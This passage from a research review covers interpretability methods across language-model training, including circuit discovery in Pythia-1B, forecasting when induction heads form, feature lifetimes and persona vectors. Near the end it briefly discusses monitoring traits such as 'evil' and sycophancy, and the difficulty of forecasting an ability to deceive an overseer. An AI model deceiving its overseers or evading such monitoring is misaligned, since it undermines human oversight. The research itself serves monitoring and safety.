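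The results across training are more encouraging. The model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every checkpoint, but a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did. The simplest map that works might therefore be a useful measure of development. But even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

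The flexible maps failed on test sentences with names that weren't in their training data, which exposed the problem. This makes generalisation the natural reply to the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Geiger and colleagues also argue for judging maps by generalisation and prediction. They connect the problem to an older one in philosophy, where "triviality arguments" convinced many that matching a physical system's states to a program's states is too weak a test of whether the system runs the program.

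### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a successful swap can join two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation.

Suppose one number in the activations is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and later parts of the model don't use it to choose a verb. A second number makes the verb plural when it is above 0. It is −0.5 for both nouns because both are singular. Swapping either number alone between the nouns leaves the verb singular. But a search could choose the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally. "Man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "woman" is at (1, −0.5). Giving "man" the same position along the diagonal as "woman" moves it to (0, 0.5), so the model predicts "are" instead of "is". This makes it look as if the noun's gender controls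 whether the verb is plural.

The researchers found a map like this in Pythia-1B, even though the hypothesis was implausible. A more plausible hypothesis is that a model uses a carry when it adds. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone don't find a carry that works in swaps, but adding a more general linear map on just two dimensions makes the swaps work well. However, removing those two dimensions only reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The same approach could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. The model may have compensated for the missing dimensions, but these results make it unlikely that the swaps had found the model's real carry.

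Plotting the two dimensions also helps distinguish real features from false ones. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural nouns already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which a swap activates a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an explanation that uses such directions isn't necessarily wrong. A reliable swap may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but it doesn't establish when a mechanism formed, because the search would join the two directions even if they appeared at different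 times.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Isolation tests whether a proposed circuit can do the task without the rest of the network. More than one circuit can pass this test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternatives in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

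Researchers found 85 different circuits in a network that computes XOR, each of which gave the right answer every time by itself. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, which assign a logical operation such as AND or OR to every neuron. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". When the researchers searched the network for two candidate algorithms, both fitted perfectly, with 159 perfect mappings in all.

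As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. A language model learns far more tasks, which might limit the number of interpretations, but it also has far more components, which might increase it.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect alternatives in large models. Twenty connections have more than a million subsets. If the combined contribution of a subset can take only 1,000 distinguishable values, more than 1,000 subsets must share at least one of those values. When the model's top answer scores well above the others, small differences between subsets don't change the prediction. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested subsets of neurons in language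 models from three families and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence was low and less common when it was high.

These circuits may, however, be different samples of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this, because the shared core of connections it found achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in four of the five Pythia models. The paper's tests also detected the difference in small transformers that did use different components for two rules.

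*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) disputes how widely this reply applies, because the circuits compared in the paper were not functionally interchangeable. It seems necessary to test in each case whether two circuits count as one mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues give a pragmatic reply, suggesting that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts or controls the model's behaviour well enough. For people who want a single explanation, they recommend stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the options to one explanation.

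How the isolation test is run also affects the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares keeping only the selected connections with the more common practice of keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Bushnaq and colleagues make the test stricter in another way, by adversarially ablating parameter subcomponents.

Anyone comparing circuits between checkpoints would therefore need to repeat the search several times at each checkpoint to see how much of the variation comes from the search method.

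### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, applied several of these tests to Pythia-1B. They used all 154 of its checkpoints to study how it closes nested brackets. Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

A known way to solve the task is to keep a stack, a list of the brackets still open. A program adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes, so the next closing bracket must match whatever is on top. Pythia-1B learns this only partly. With four types of bracket, it predicts the correct closing bracket about 60% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are often legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

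Decoding shows why the untrained network is an important control. With two types of bracket, a probe on layer 2 could read nesting depth at step 0 with an R² of 0.864, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This is probably because random attention heads already average over earlier tokens, which gives a rough count of opening and closing brackets. In contrast, the R² for the distance back to the most recent open bracket rose from 0.034 at step 0 to 0.558 at step 2,000 and 0.684 at the end of training. Someone who looked only at the final model would have found both concepts and could easily have concluded that the model had learned both.

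To find the circuit, the researchers removed each component in turn. They also started from a heavily ablated model and restored components until the model recovered 80% of its original preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. They then used other tests to help assign 26 components to five stages, listed here with layers numbered from 0.

| Stage | Main components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | All eight heads and the MLP in layer 0 |
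| Update the stack | The MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three early heads |
| Read which type must close next | Five heads in layers 7 to 14 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | The MLP in layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | The MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

In the most important test, the researchers removed the model's representation of the stack. They represented each of six stack positions with four directions, one for whether the position was occupied and three for which of the four types it held. They fitted these 24 directions on one set of strings and tested them on 384 new ones. Removing the directions from the outputs of the stack-updating components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

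This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions, but the random control is weaker than it looks. On similar strings, the fitted stack code accounted for about 8% of the variation in layer 5 activations, while a random set of 24 directions out of the model's 2,048 would typically account for only about 1%. A stricter control would remove directions that account for as much variation as the stack code does. Another experiment partly addresses this problem. Removing the stack directions made the stack's contents much harder for a fixed probe to read, while removing random directions hardly affected the probe.

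One of the other tests resembles an interchange intervention. A head in layer 14 attends to the opening bracket that needs closing. The researchers replaced that bracket's key with that of a different type of bracket at the same position in another string. The head's average attention to the bracket fell from 0.183 to 0.063, so its attention depends partly on bracket type and not just on position. But this tests only the attention of one head. A full interchange intervention would insert the stack from another string and check whether the model then predicts the closing bracket that matches the inserted stack.

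The researchers also tested how much of the model's behaviour the named concepts explain by themselves. When they restricted 24 components to directions for the current token, the stack, the position and the answer, the model kept about 76% of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. Adding 64 more directions per component raised this to 92%, so the named concepts account for much of the behaviour but leave out some useful information. The other components ran normally, so this didn't test the circuit in complete isolation.

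Removing the same stack directions lowered accuracy on brackets in natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%. The stack therefore matters outside artificial strings, though this test had only 177 closing brackets.

### How the circuit changed during training

The heads that the model relies on also change between checkpoints. The table shows how far the model's preference for the correct bracket fell when each of three heads in layer 7 was removed. A negative number means the preference rose.

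| Head removed | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Head 4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Head 5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

Ablating heads one at a time can give badly misleading results, as it does for the eight heads in layer 0. At step 32,000, the separate effects of removing each head added up to only 0.08, but removing all eight together had an effect of 2.80. By the end of training, the two figures were 1.33 and 1.56. The model's preference for the right bracket was almost the same at both checkpoints. The heads had become less able to replace one another, so single ablations alone would have made it look as if the group became important late in training.

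The choice of replacement mattered here too. In a separate test on the final model, zeroing all eight heads reduced the preference by 1.78 on artificial strings, but replacing each head's output with its average at that position reduced it by only 0.14. On natural text, zeroing reduced the preference by 2.28 and averaging by 1.69. Most of the heads' contribution on artificial strings was therefore the same for every string.

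The search for the smallest sufficient set of components found 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at the end of training. The circuit may have become more compact, but without repeated searches at each checkpoint it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from variation in the search.

### Comparing the circuit with the shape of the loss

The main aim of Ji and colleagues was to find out whether the geometry of the loss picks out the same components as ablation. If it did, researchers could monitor every component automatically instead of working out each circuit by hand. They measured how quickly the model's predictions change when one component's weights move slightly. For a small random movement of size r, the average change is approximately

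A · r²

where A is half the trace of the Fisher information matrix. A large A means that the component's weights are tightly constrained.

For each component, they compared changes in A between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing the component, after accounting for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 means the two sets of changes have the same rank order and 0 means no relationship, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. The median correlation between the values themselves was only 0.15.

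Most of this agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. The correlation between each component's A and the median ablation effect of all components was still 0.50, so knowing which component A came from added very little. This weakens the case for using A to find where a circuit is forming, though A might still help show when the whole model is changing.

A different measure, the sensitivity of the model's predictions to scaling a component's output slightly up or down, tracked the ablation effect of individual components much more closely. Changes in the two had a correlation of 0.97. This agreement is partly expected, because scaling an output down slightly is a weak form of ablation.

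Like single ablations, the measurements based on A can miss the effect of removing several heads together. For the eight heads in layer 0, changes in the sum of their A values had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

For the final checkpoint, the researchers also estimated each component's LLC. The ranking of components by LLC had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by ablation. Its correlation with the ranking by A was 0.997, so at these settings the LLC added hardly any information beyond ordinary curvature.

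The study also raises doubts about other LLC estimates for models of this size. With standard settings, the usual method moved the weights by at least about three times their typical size and never stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved. At least 21 of 24 tests gave negative estimates, which are impossible for an LLC. Ji and colleagues avoided this by moving the weights much less.

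On natural bracket text, the correlation between the LLC estimates and ablation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. The researchers hadn't identified the circuit on natural text, but they didn't need it for this comparison, which covered all 144 components. The result also depended on how they moved the weights. Their main version scaled each movement to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they used the same absolute scale for every weight, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The estimates therefore vary with the choice of scale, even though the true LLC doesn't depend on it.

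## How well early concepts predict the parts that form later

If a concept or part that forms early helps to build others, researchers should be able to use it to predict them. How much such a prediction proves depends on when they made it:

- *Correlation after the fact:* Researchers already know the outcome and look for an earlier measurement that goes with it.
- *Held-out prediction:* They fit a rule to some of their cases and test it on the rest.
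- *Forecast:* They fix the rule, including its numbers, before they train the models that will test it.

A held-out prediction is less likely to succeed by chance than a correlation found after the fact, because the rule isn't fitted to the test cases. But researchers who already have all the data can still try several methods and keep the one that predicts best. They can't do this if they make the prediction before the later data exist.

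Most of this work is about induction heads, because researchers know how they work and can measure them at every checkpoint.

### Predicting induction heads from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads start to form:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

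Here B is the batch size, in sequences per step, and C is the context size, in tokens per sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the steps by 23% but raises the tokens by 55%.

The researchers fitted the formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986, but this only shows how well the formula fits the models used to set its constants. The correlation also overstates how well the formula predicts the number of steps. The number of tokens is the number of steps times the batch size (B) times the context size (C), so B and C affect both the prediction and the observation, and even a poor estimate of the steps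 could give a high correlation.

A fairer test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of steps for the other seven. Aoyama and colleagues did this five times with different groups. The R² on the held-out models ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, which is still very good. Model size made no significant difference.

The formula doesn't account for the training text, so the researchers tested the text's effect separately. They first varied the share of natural-text passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. Increasing this share made induction heads stronger and made them grow faster, but had no significant effect on when they started to form. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

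They then trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled two properties. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. *Reliability* is how often such a token has the same successor as before, as when "Dursley" follows "Mrs" again. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The threshold is about 0.37 if 10% of tokens are repeats and about 0.89 if only 1% are. The number of repeated pairs isn't enough to predict whether induction heads will form. They formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with those values swapped, even though both settings give the same number of repeated pairs.

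In these experiments, the training text mostly determined whether induction heads formed, and the training settings determined when. The threshold is again a correlation found after the fact, because it was derived from the same models it describes.

### Forecasting individual training runs

The formula gives the same result for every run with the same settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between such runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, changing only the random seed, and recorded when each one learned to copy repeated sequences, which ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400.

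Howe used the previous-token head, the first part of the induction circuit, as the early signal. An alarm went off when the strongest such head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The rank correlation between the time of the alarm and the time the model learned to copy was 0.977, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe therefore argues that researchers should always report the warning time along with the correlation.

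Howe used half the runs to set a prediction interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The other 15 runs all fell inside it. Without the alarm, an interval covering all 30 runs would need to be 1,750 steps wide instead of 300. The narrow range suggests that chance matters less in the last stage than Dong's account implies, at least in this small model.

Three further tests were strict forecasts, because Howe fixed each rule before training new models under conditions the rule had never covered, and scored them only once. Each test also included "blocked" runs that could not develop the ability, for example because the text contained no repetition.

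| New condition | Predicted interval | Runs inside it | False alarms on blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | None |
| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | None |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | None |

The last test used a different rule because halving either the learning rate or the batch size had more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the event. The new rule relied on the alarm coming at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, about 84% across 80 runs. It is much less precise than the old rule. An alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, so all five runs falling inside it is weaker evidence than it looks. But in those runs the event came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step,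 close to the 1.19 that Howe expected.

In the first language, previous-token heads were useful only for copying. To look for conditions that would make the alarm fail, Howe designed another language in which the previous token helped predict the next one even without repetition. There, the alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, although none could form induction heads. A previous-token head is therefore a good sign of a coming induction head only if the model has no other use for previous-token heads.

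Requiring a second sign fixed the problem. The new alarm went off only when the previous-token head was present and copying had started to improve slightly. It gave no false alarms on the blocked runs, ranked the 10 ordinary runs perfectly and went off a median of 1,900 steps in advance.

Public checkpoints confirm that previous-token heads form before induction heads, but they are too far apart to test forecasts for individual runs. Howe examined five Pythia training runs, with models of up to 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.37 and the induction score was only 0.019. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score had jumped to about 0.93, so the formula's prediction of 820 million tokens was somewhat early. Two generations of OLMo models also had previous-token heads before they could copy well. But all five Pythia runs made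 the jump between the same two checkpoints, so we can't tell which run made it first.

### Predicting which features will last

Howe's signal is a known part of the circuit it predicts. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) made a more general attempt to predict which of a model's thousands of early features would last. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models (160 and 410 million parameters) at training steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000.

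Features were matched between checkpoints by how their activations correlated on the same 20,000 tokens. The matching used the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and any pair with a correlation below 0.5 was rejected. A feature counted as lasting if it could be followed through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 lasting features and the larger one had 49.

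Most of these features were present by step 1,000, partly because of how they are defined. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 has only three checkpoints left, too few to qualify.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to pick out the lasting features using measures of their behavior at step 1,000, such as how widely they fired and how many other features fired on a subset of the same tokens. On held-out features, the AUC was 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one, which means the classifier scores a random lasting feature above a random one that didn't last about four times in five.

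The score is much less useful for finding particular features. In the smaller model, 37 of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000 lasted. Of the 37 features with the highest scores, only four (11%) lasted, which is about nine times the rate expected by chance.

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the lasting features mattered by removing all of them at once and comparing the effect with that of removing two other groups of about the same size. The table shows how much each removal raised the loss, with 95% intervals.

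| Features removed | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similar position in the hierarchy, but shorter-lived | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy, similar firing rate | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The hierarchy is based on which features fire only on a subset of the tokens that activate another feature. In the larger model, removing the lasting features clearly did the most damage. In the smaller model, the intervals for the lasting and shorter-lived features overlap a lot, so the difference could be due to chance.

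The damage also came from features that most people wouldn't call concepts. In the smaller model, removing together the 32 lasting features with reasonably clear meanings, such as words that introduce a sentence, raised the loss by 0.001. Removing the other 19, many of which responded to encoding errors or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, raised it by 0.91, though with a very wide interval (0.06 to 2.55).

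How broadly a feature fired was the best predictor of whether it would last, but this may be because broad features are easier to match. A feature counts as alive only if it fires on at least 100 tokens, or 0.5% of the sample. At the end of training in the larger model, a typical feature at the bottom of the hierarchy fired on about 180 tokens and one at the top on about 960. The narrow feature would therefore count as dead after losing about 45% of its tokens, and the broad one only after losing about 90%. Differences between sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds might also affect narrow features more.

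Stecher and colleagues found similar numbers of lasting features with other training seeds, but this doesn't settle the question, because broad features would be easier to match in every run. A better control would be to train two sparse autoencoders on the same checkpoint and match their features. If narrow features failed to match more often even though the model was the same, part of their short life would be measurement error. The ablation results give some reason to think that lasting features are more than an artefact of breadth, since ablating features with similar firing rates at the bottom of the hierarchy did less damage. But they don't show how much of the AUC would remain after correcting for ease of matching.

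The researchers also describe lasting features as seeds that "recruit" later ones, because by the end of training 64% of active features in the smaller model belonged to a hierarchy under a lasting feature. This is a correlation, and a feature that fires at the start of sentences will overlap with many narrower features that appear later, whether or not it helped them form. Testing for recruitment would require suppressing the early feature during training.

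### Circuit shape and new concepts

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, studied models that had to learn something new after they had finished training. They took facts about 1,000 real concepts, such as what a dog can do, and replaced the concepts' names with invented ones. They trained GPT-2 Large on these facts, then on unrelated biographies to make it forget some of the facts.

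For each concept, researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that kept at least 70% of the model's performance on facts about that concept. They described the circuit's shape with four measures, including density, the share of possible connections it contains. The rank correlations between these measures and how well the model learned each concept were between 0.41 and 0.45, and those with how much it later forgot were between 0.43 and 0.46. Random circuits of the same size showed no such relationship. In three newer models, the correlations ranged from about 0.15 to 0.42.

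A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank. Whether it counts as a prediction depends on when Yao and colleagues measured the circuits, and they don't give the checkpoint for the main correlations. In two follow-up experiments, they measured the circuits once, after the model had learned the concepts and before it started to forget them. A circuit measured at that point can predict forgetting, but the learning has already happened, so it's best not to treat the correlation with learning as a prediction.

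Even for forgetting, circuit density may have no special role. Concepts that the model had learned well also tended to be forgotten the most, perhaps just because there was more to forget. If dense circuits are a sign of strong learning, they would be associated with greater forgetting for the same reason.

In one follow-up experiment, the researchers taught the model a different set of facts, this time about the real world, and used the measure to choose which ones to repeat during later training, picking the concepts with the densest circuits. When they repeated 1% of the material, the model's accuracy on the original facts was 22.5%, compared with 11.8% when they chose at random and 15.2% when they chose by gradient size. Choosing by circuit density beat both alternatives at every amount of repetition they tried. This comes closer to a forecast, because they had to choose before they knew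 what the model would forget, but they tested only one model.

Another experiment is more relevant to whether existing concepts affect later parts. The model first learned one type of knowledge, such as what things are used for, and then another, such as which category they belong to. For comparison, other copies were trained on biographies before learning the second type. Across 20 combinations, the more the first type helped with the second, the less the final circuit resembled the one that formed after the biographies (a rank correlation of −0.76).

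What a model already knows can change which circuit it forms next, and the change is larger when the earlier knowledge is more helpful. The circuits may also differ partly because they contain remnants of the first type of knowledge, or because the circuit search varies. Since the researchers measured the circuits at the end, the experiment shows that earlier learning matters, but it does not predict which connections will change.

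### Speeding up a circuit with chosen data

If researchers understand what a part needs in order to form, they should be able to change its timing by changing the data, as Wang and Murfet did when they gave repeated text more weight. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, developed a way to find the individual training texts that matter most. It estimates how a head's score would change if one text counted slightly more, using

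influence = −(gradient of the text's loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the head's score)

Both gradients cover only that head's weights, and H describes how the loss curves in those directions. The researchers calculated this for the texts that Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters saw while their induction heads were forming. They then retrained the models on changed data.

Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened induction heads. Repeating these texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random texts had little effect. The influential texts were often highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and a meaningless string of repeated letters. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads.

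But the heads eventually reached similar scores in all versions. The induction score still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts. So induction heads don't seem to depend on any small set of texts, and the choice of data mainly affects how fast they form.

The method requires a score for the head and knowledge of when it forms, so someone must have seen the head develop at least once. After that, the results can transfer to other models. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model find patterns in the most influential texts for the smallest Pythia model and write code to generate similar texts. The generated text also made induction heads form faster in the larger models.

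Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tested whether such a head start lasts. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens as an ordinary model, but used the influence scores to choose which 1.2 billion tokens it read first. This model reached the ordinary model's final validation score after 82 billion tokens and was still ahead at the end.

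Texts chosen for their influence while the circuit was forming worked better than texts chosen for their influence on the finished circuit. So the data that help build a part differ somewhat from the data that affect it later. Lee and colleagues similarly found that the effect of repeated text depends on when the model sees it.

In a separate experiment, early training on the circuit also helped a 350-million-parameter model learn facts later. The researchers controlled whether the model got this training, so the result is better evidence than a correlation that an early part can help with later learning. But the text chosen for this training could also have helped in ways unrelated to the circuit. In a 160-million-parameter model, training on the same texts in a better order improved predictions on mathematics and code but not on web pages.

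### Persona directions

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a character trait, such as being evil or flattering the user. Researchers find it by prompting the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and taking the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Adding the vector to the residual stream while the model writes should make the trait stronger.

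Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and could do so within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors also worked on the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The directions may have existed even earlier, because the method only works once the model can write coherent text. Traits developed at different times. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" vector still had only a weak effect at the end of pretraining.

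Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that early persona vectors still control the same traits in later models, which makes them useful for monitoring those traits. They cite earlier work that used persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning and filter out unsafe training data, but their own transfer experiments didn't test whether an early vector can predict if a trait will become stronger or weaker. For example, nothing in the early vectors indicated that fine-tuning on sample answers would reduce the effect of the "impolite" vector, while the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors would lose strength only in the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.

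To make a real forecast, researchers would measure how far the answers in a planned fine-tuning dataset lie along an early persona vector. Before fine-tuning the model, they would write down how much they expect the trait to change.

### Forecasting an ability nobody has identified

Howe's blind tests are the strongest evidence that researchers can forecast when a part will form. The tests cover one ability in small models trained on artificial languages, and Howe lists several obstacles to doing the same for a frontier model.

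The most serious problem with using early signs to predict later abilities is that someone has to know which sign to look for, as researchers did for induction heads. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for most of the abilities that safety researchers worry about, such as deceiving an overseer. Researchers couldn't build an alarm for such an ability until a model had it and someone had worked out how it functions.

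Companies also usually train a frontier model only once, so they can't calibrate an interval on 15 runs or count false alarms in runs where the ability never appears. Howe suggests building a collection of smaller models in which the ability is blocked by removing either the relevant data or a necessary part of the architecture. Removing repeated text is enough to block copying, but it would be much harder to block an ability that draws on many kinds of text.

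A change in the training method can also make an alarm that worked before useless. In an earlier part of the study, Howe used 466 runs of networks that showed grokking. An alarm that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. When Howe changed the training to control the size of the weights, the warning time fell to zero, because the change disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms.

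Abilities can also fade. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. An alarm triggered only by the first appearance of an ability would not detect this decline.

To forecast an ability that nobody has identified, researchers would need a signal that doesn't depend on knowing what to look for. Howe tried one in the grokking experiments, measuring the overall structure of the activations without using labels. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, more than any other signal. On new runs, it gave a warning even when the network never learned to generalise, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the changes made to the training.
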